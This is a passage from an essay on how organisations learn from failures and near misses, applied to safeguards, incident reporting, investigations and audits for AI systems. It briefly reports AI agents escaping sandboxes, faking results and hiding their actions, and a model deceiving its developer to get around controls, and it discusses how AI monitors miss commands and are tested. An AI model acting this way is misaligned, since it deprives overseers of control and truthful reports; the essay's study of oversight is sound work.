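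The nurses worked hard. Nine of the ten whom the researchers followed for a whole shift stayed late without pay, by 45 minutes on average. But their hospitals admired people who coped alone, left nurses little spare time and kept managers at a distance. Workarounds took up about 33 minutes of each eight-hour shift. Reporting a shortage might save the hospital far more time than it takes, but most of the saving goes to other nurses on other days, so a busy nurse has little reason to report one.

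Tucker and Edmondson mostly chose hospitals with a reputation for excellent nursing, so bad management does not easily explain their findings. However, they did a third of their observation at one small hospital, and they could have missed nurses raising problems at later meetings. The study also counts against blaming technical fixes in particular, because the protection came from skilled, conscientious people and still hid problems, just as a filter might.

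### How repair crowds out prevention

Repenning and Sterman (2001), in *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened*, explained how a whole organisation can get stuck in this way, using a model based on more than a dozen case studies of companies. In the model, output depends on how many hours people work and how much they produce per hour, which they call capability. Maintenance, training and improvement raise capability, and it declines without them, but both effects appear only after a delay.

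Suppose each worker on a production line spends 36 hours a week on production, four on maintenance and two on breaks. An hour of production yields 10 units, so each worker makes 360 a week. Managers want 420, which would take six more hours of production, and they press people to work harder. The workers first give up their two hours of breaks, then skip the four hours of maintenance, and output reaches 420.

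In Repenning and Sterman's example, pressure from managers leads people to work two more hours and take four hours from maintenance. The managers see six hours' worth of extra output but not the skipped maintenance, so they overestimate the effect of their pressure by a factor of three and conclude that people had been slacking.

Then the machines wear out. If output per hour falls by 2% a month, it will be about 8.5 units after eight months, and 42 hours of work will produce only 357 units, less than before the push. By then no maintenance is left to cut. The managers remember that pressure worked last time, so they apply more. If they restored the maintenance instead, output would at first drop to about 323 units, and they might well decide that maintenance was a waste of time and stop again.

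Repenning and Sterman call this the capability trap and describe two companies that escaped it. One of them, the chemical company Du Pont, found that it was spending 10–30% more on maintenance than the industry's leaders, while its plants had 10–15% less uptime. It built a game in which staff ran a simulated plant and saw that preventive maintenance makes results worse before it makes them better. At plants that joined the programme by the end of 1993, maintenance costs fell by 20% on average, while at 23 comparable plants they rose by 7%. Pump reliability also improved faster at the plants in the programme. Du Pont did not assign plants at random, so the ones that joined may already have had better managers.

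At BP's refinery in Lima, Ohio, maintenance costs rose by 30% in the first six months of a similar programme. The average time between pump failures eventually increased from 12 months to 58, and safety incidents fell by a factor of four. People on one team had known for eight years that the plant was wasting butane by burning it off, and how to stop it. The team fixed the problem in two weeks for $5,000, which saved $1.5 million a year.

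The model suggests how safeguards could delay learning, though it doesn't include any and so can't show that they do. Skipping maintenance is tempting because nothing bad happens for a while, and a safeguard that keeps the first failures from doing harm would lengthen that period. The model also suggests that telling staff to look for root causes will achieve little unless managers give them time to do it and accept lower output in the meantime.

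### When a near miss looks like a success

People can learn from a near miss with little harm done, but they may not see it as a failure. In *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students, NASA employees and NASA contractors to rate the manager of a fictional space project, who had skipped a review to save time and had not looked into a possible design flaw. In one version the mission succeeded, in another the flaw caused trouble but the spacecraft survived by luck, and in a third the spacecraft was lost.

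Participants rated the manager about as highly after the near miss as after the success, and differently after the failure. Since the manager had made the same decisions each time, the ratings depended on luck. An organisation that judges people this way will promote some managers for decisions that nearly caused a disaster.

In further experiments, Dillon and Tinsley tested what people do after learning of a near miss. Participants controlled a simulated Mars rover and decided whether to drive in conditions that could damage its wheels. All of them received data on failures, but only some also read a paragraph about earlier near misses. Those who read it chose the riskier option more often.

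Becoming somewhat bolder after a near miss can be reasonable, because surviving a danger is evidence about how dangerous it is. Suppose a driver thinks the chance of a wheel failing in a storm is equally likely to be 10% or 40%, an average of 25%. After one storm without a failure, the estimate should fall to 22%. Dillon and Tinsley considered this explanation but concluded that people felt safer after a near miss without necessarily lowering their estimate of the probability.

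Near misses can also make people more careful. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) studied both reactions in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, using scenarios that included a hurricane and an oil rig in the path of a storm. AIHA's *Interpreting near misses* explains that the same event can look "resilient" (people prevented the accident) or "vulnerable" (only luck did). Near misses reassure people much more often than they alarm them.

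These researchers study good outcomes that depended on chance, but chance may play no part when a monitor blocks a command on an AI system. If the monitor stops every command of that kind, the engineers are right to feel safe when it stops another. If it stops only 90% of them, the command had a one in ten chance of getting through, and the engineers were partly lucky. The alert looks the same in both cases, so the engineers can't interpret it correctly without knowing how often the monitor fails.

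Leaders may be able to influence whether staff see an anomaly as a near miss. BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* describes a study of anomalies on NASA's unmanned missions from 1989 to 2010. NASA recognised more anomalies as near misses when its leaders emphasised safety over goals such as efficiency, and when they stressed the importance of a project. These are correlations, and missions that leaders considered important may also have received closer inspection.

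### Whether failure teaches more than success

Peter Madsen and Vinit Desai studied learning from real failures in *Failing to Learn?* (2010), using data on more than 4,600 space launches between 1957 and 2004, of which 426 failed. *Making the Most of Failure*, a strategy+business article on their study, reports that organisations that had experienced failures were less likely to fail later than those that had not. It also reports that organisations kept 89% of what they learned from failures after one year, but only 34% of what they learned from successes. At those rates, they would keep about 70% of the lessons from failures and 4% of those from successes after three years.

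NASA's response to losing foam from the space shuttle fits this pattern. When Atlantis lost a piece of foam during a launch in 2002 and returned safely, NASA barely investigated. After foam destroyed Columbia a few months later, investigators examined 30,000 documents, conducted more than 200 interviews and recommended 29 changes.

The usual statistical method in this field can indicate learning where there is none. It uses running totals of an organisation's past successes and failures to predict whether each new attempt will fail. *The Empirics of Learning from Failure* applied this method to random sequences of 1,000 events, each with a 1% chance of failure. No learning was possible in these sequences, but the method found statistically significant learning from failure far more often than it should have.

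The error comes from how the totals grow. Between failures, the total of successes rises while the total of failures stays the same. Each such stretch ends in a failure, so successes seem to make failure more likely. After the total of failures goes up, a new run of successes begins, so failures seem to make people safer.

The researchers list Madsen and Desai's study among those that used this kind of model. They give a good reason not to rely on figures as precise as 89% and 34%, but they don't claim to have refuted the study, because other details of a study may reduce the problem.

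They also ran a better test, on about 112,000 American liver transplants. If hospitals learn from failure, a death within a day of one transplant should make such a death less likely after the next transplant at the same hospital. It was more likely, by about 0.8 percentage points on a base of roughly 1%, though the estimate is imprecise. This is weak evidence against learning. Deaths may come close together because the same problem persists at a hospital, and the next transplant came about nine days later on average, leaving little time to change anything.

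In *Learning From Complexity*, Haunschild and Sullivan (2002) studied accidents and less serious incidents at American airlines from 1983 to 1997, and found that an airline's accident rate fell more when its earlier errors had varied causes. Varied errors force people to search more widely for explanations, whereas similar errors make it easy to settle on a simple one, such as blaming the pilot. According to a working-paper version, only specialist airlines learned from the variety of their own accidents, while generalists learned from other airlines and from better technology. The statistical warning applies here too, because this study also used a running total of past accidents.

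A later study, *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near-Misses* (Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley, 2016), examined airline events that had done no harm. The Daily Universe's *BYU study shows inspecting airline near misses could improve safety* (2016) reports that airlines improved after their own and other airlines' accidents, but improved after near misses only when the danger was obvious. Madsen believes that airlines pay more attention to near misses than any other industry, but that the near misses they consider benign may be "slipping through the cracks".

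### What a safeguard costs in lost lessons

Judging by these studies, organisations probably learn more reliably from harm than from near misses. A safeguard that turns harm into near misses could therefore delay learning, as the critics claim. None of the studies tests that claim directly, because none compares organisations with stronger and weaker safeguards.

Even if the critics are right, the delay may be worth accepting. Suppose a company's AI agents make 20 dangerous mistakes a year, and each one that does harm leads to a repair that makes future mistakes 2% less frequent.

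| | Harmful mistakes in five years | Dangerous mistakes a year after that |
|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 59 | 6 |
| Safeguard that stops 90%, company learns only from harm | 9 | 17 |
| Same safeguard, company also learns from what it stops | 6 | 6 |

A company that learns only from harm learns more slowly with the safeguard, but it suffers 50 fewer harmful mistakes. The slower learning becomes a serious problem if the safeguard suddenly stops working, because the company then faces 17 harmful mistakes a year instead of 6. If those could include a catastrophe, the earlier reduction in harm might not make up for it. The company can avoid the slower learning by treating blocked mistakes as seriously as harmful ones, though it would have to investigate about 59 mistakes instead of 9.

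### Reporting close calls

Aviation tries to collect such lessons through confidential reporting. Since 1976, American flight crews have been able to report mistakes and near misses to NASA, which has no power to punish them. Houston, McClure and Crowe describe a report from the co-pilot of an airliner heading for San Diego. The captain pulled up to avoid a Navy jet, and the aircraft passed within about 100 feet of each other. They also found that NASA had few staff to handle a growing number of reports.

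Nobody has run a trial to measure how much this system reduces accidents. The number of reports is a poor measure of safety because it also depends on how willing people are to report. If a company has 100 near misses a year and staff report 10% of them, managers see 10. If near misses fall to 50 and staff report 60%, managers see 30, so the company looks more dangerous even though near misses have halved.

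The evidence from hospitals is better, but not very encouraging. In *How Effective Are Incident-Reporting Systems for Improving Patient Safety?* (2015), Stavropoulou, Doherty and Tosey reviewed studies of hospital reporting. They found some evidence of single-loop learning, such as changes to a procedure, but little evidence that hospitals addressed the management problems behind the errors or that patients did better.

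Some AI developers now have a legal duty to report incidents. Since August 2025 the European Union's AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents, defined as those that have caused harm such as a death or serious damage to property. A California law in force since January 2026 gives large developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. Most of the incident categories in the California law also involve actual harm, but one covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that shows an increased risk of catastrophe.

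These laws are too new for anyone to have measured their effect. They concentrate on accidents, which companies already have strong reasons to study. The research on airlines suggests that requiring companies to report near misses, especially those that look harmless, would add more to what they learn.

### Investigators from outside

An incident report seldom explains why the incident happened. In American aviation, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) determines probable causes and recommends changes, but it cannot impose them. Its independence from the regulator matters because the regulator's own decisions may be among the causes, as they were in the 737 MAX crashes. Aviation became much safer while bodies like the NTSB were investigating accidents, but so many other things improved that nobody can say how much the investigations contributed.

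METR wants something similar for AI, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Developers would keep systematic records of incidents in which agents acted against people's intentions, and independent researchers would lead or review investigations of the worst ones. METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, published in May 2026 with help from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, had already documented 44 such incidents, including sandbox escapes, faked results and attempts to hide what agents had done.

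METR wants investigators to establish which safeguards were active, whether the agents deceived anyone and whether they would have done something worse in other circumstances. The investigators would then look for the origin of the behaviour in training. Finally, they would judge whether the developer's planned fix would address that origin, which would turn single-loop learning into double-loop learning.

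Investigators would need to run the models themselves, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar incidents. In some cases, they might retrain a model without part of its data to see whether the behaviour disappeared. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, though investigators could publish basic facts sooner from a narrower one. METR's own investigation at OpenAI fell well short of this standard because it lasted six days and excluded the company's safeguards and planned remedies.

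Unlike people who study air crashes, AI investigators could replay an incident hundreds of times with small changes, as Anthropic did with its own. An outside team with the same access could check a company's explanation instead of having to trust it.

### Testing a safeguard on purpose

An organisation can find out whether a safeguard works without waiting for an incident. Airports insert fake weapons into the X-ray images that screeners examine, and send undercover testers through security. In 2015 American testers reportedly got banned items past screeners in 67 of 70 attempts, a weakness that years without an attack had not revealed.

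Planted threats may also keep people alert. In 2005 the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had volunteers search for tools in images resembling X-rays of luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. In later experiments, short periods with many targets and immediate feedback reduced misses. These results are good evidence that practice with planted targets can improve detection, but not that it makes an organisation question its assumptions.

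A company could test its AI monitor by planting 50 harmful commands among an agent's ordinary ones. If the monitor catches all 50, the company can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than about 6% of commands like those. But the company still wouldn't know how the monitor handles attacks its testers hadn't thought of. Outside testers can help with this, as METR did when it found gaps in OpenAI's monitoring. The test is also useless if the company responds to a failure by changing the test, as Silicon Valley Bank did with its risk model.

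### Auditors and who pays them

Outside scrutiny can reduce harm. In *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (2012), Levine, Toffel and Johnson compared Californian workplaces that the state had randomly selected for safety inspections with similar ones it had not selected. The inspected workplaces later had 9.4% fewer injuries and 26% lower injury costs.

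Those inspectors worked for the government. Private audits can easily become the empty rituals that Michael Power described, because the company being audited often chooses and pays the auditor. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) found such a system in Gujarat, India, where auditors regularly reported that factories' pollution was just below the legal limit when it was typically higher.

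The researchers and the state's regulator then changed the rules for some of the factories. They assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of their measurements. Auditors became about 80% less likely to falsely pass a factory, and the factories reduced their pollution. I think this is the best answer to the objection that audits are rituals. That was true of the original system, but audits worked once the auditors had a reason to be honest.

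In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose audits for the companies that build the most capable AI systems. Auditors would see confidential information and examine the whole company, including models it uses only internally and how it makes safety decisions. The lowest of the proposal's four levels of assurance corresponds to the best current practice and relies heavily on what the company tells the auditor. At the highest level, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but the top two levels are not yet feasible.

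Brundage and colleagues warn that auditing could become a "checkbox exercise" and make several recommendations to prevent this. They want auditors to disclose financial ties and to wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. They also want alternatives to companies paying their own auditors, and an official body that can withdraw an auditor's accreditation. An audit's conclusions would expire automatically once the facts behind them changed, which matters because a developer can alter a model within days. Nobody has yet measured whether audits of this kind make AI companies safer.

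Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had made voluntary commitments to the White House, including to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. An internal team could do the preventive work that Repenning and Sterman found companies neglecting, if managers protect its time when a release is late.

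Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors. The companies will also hire the auditors themselves, as happened in Gujarat before the experiment.
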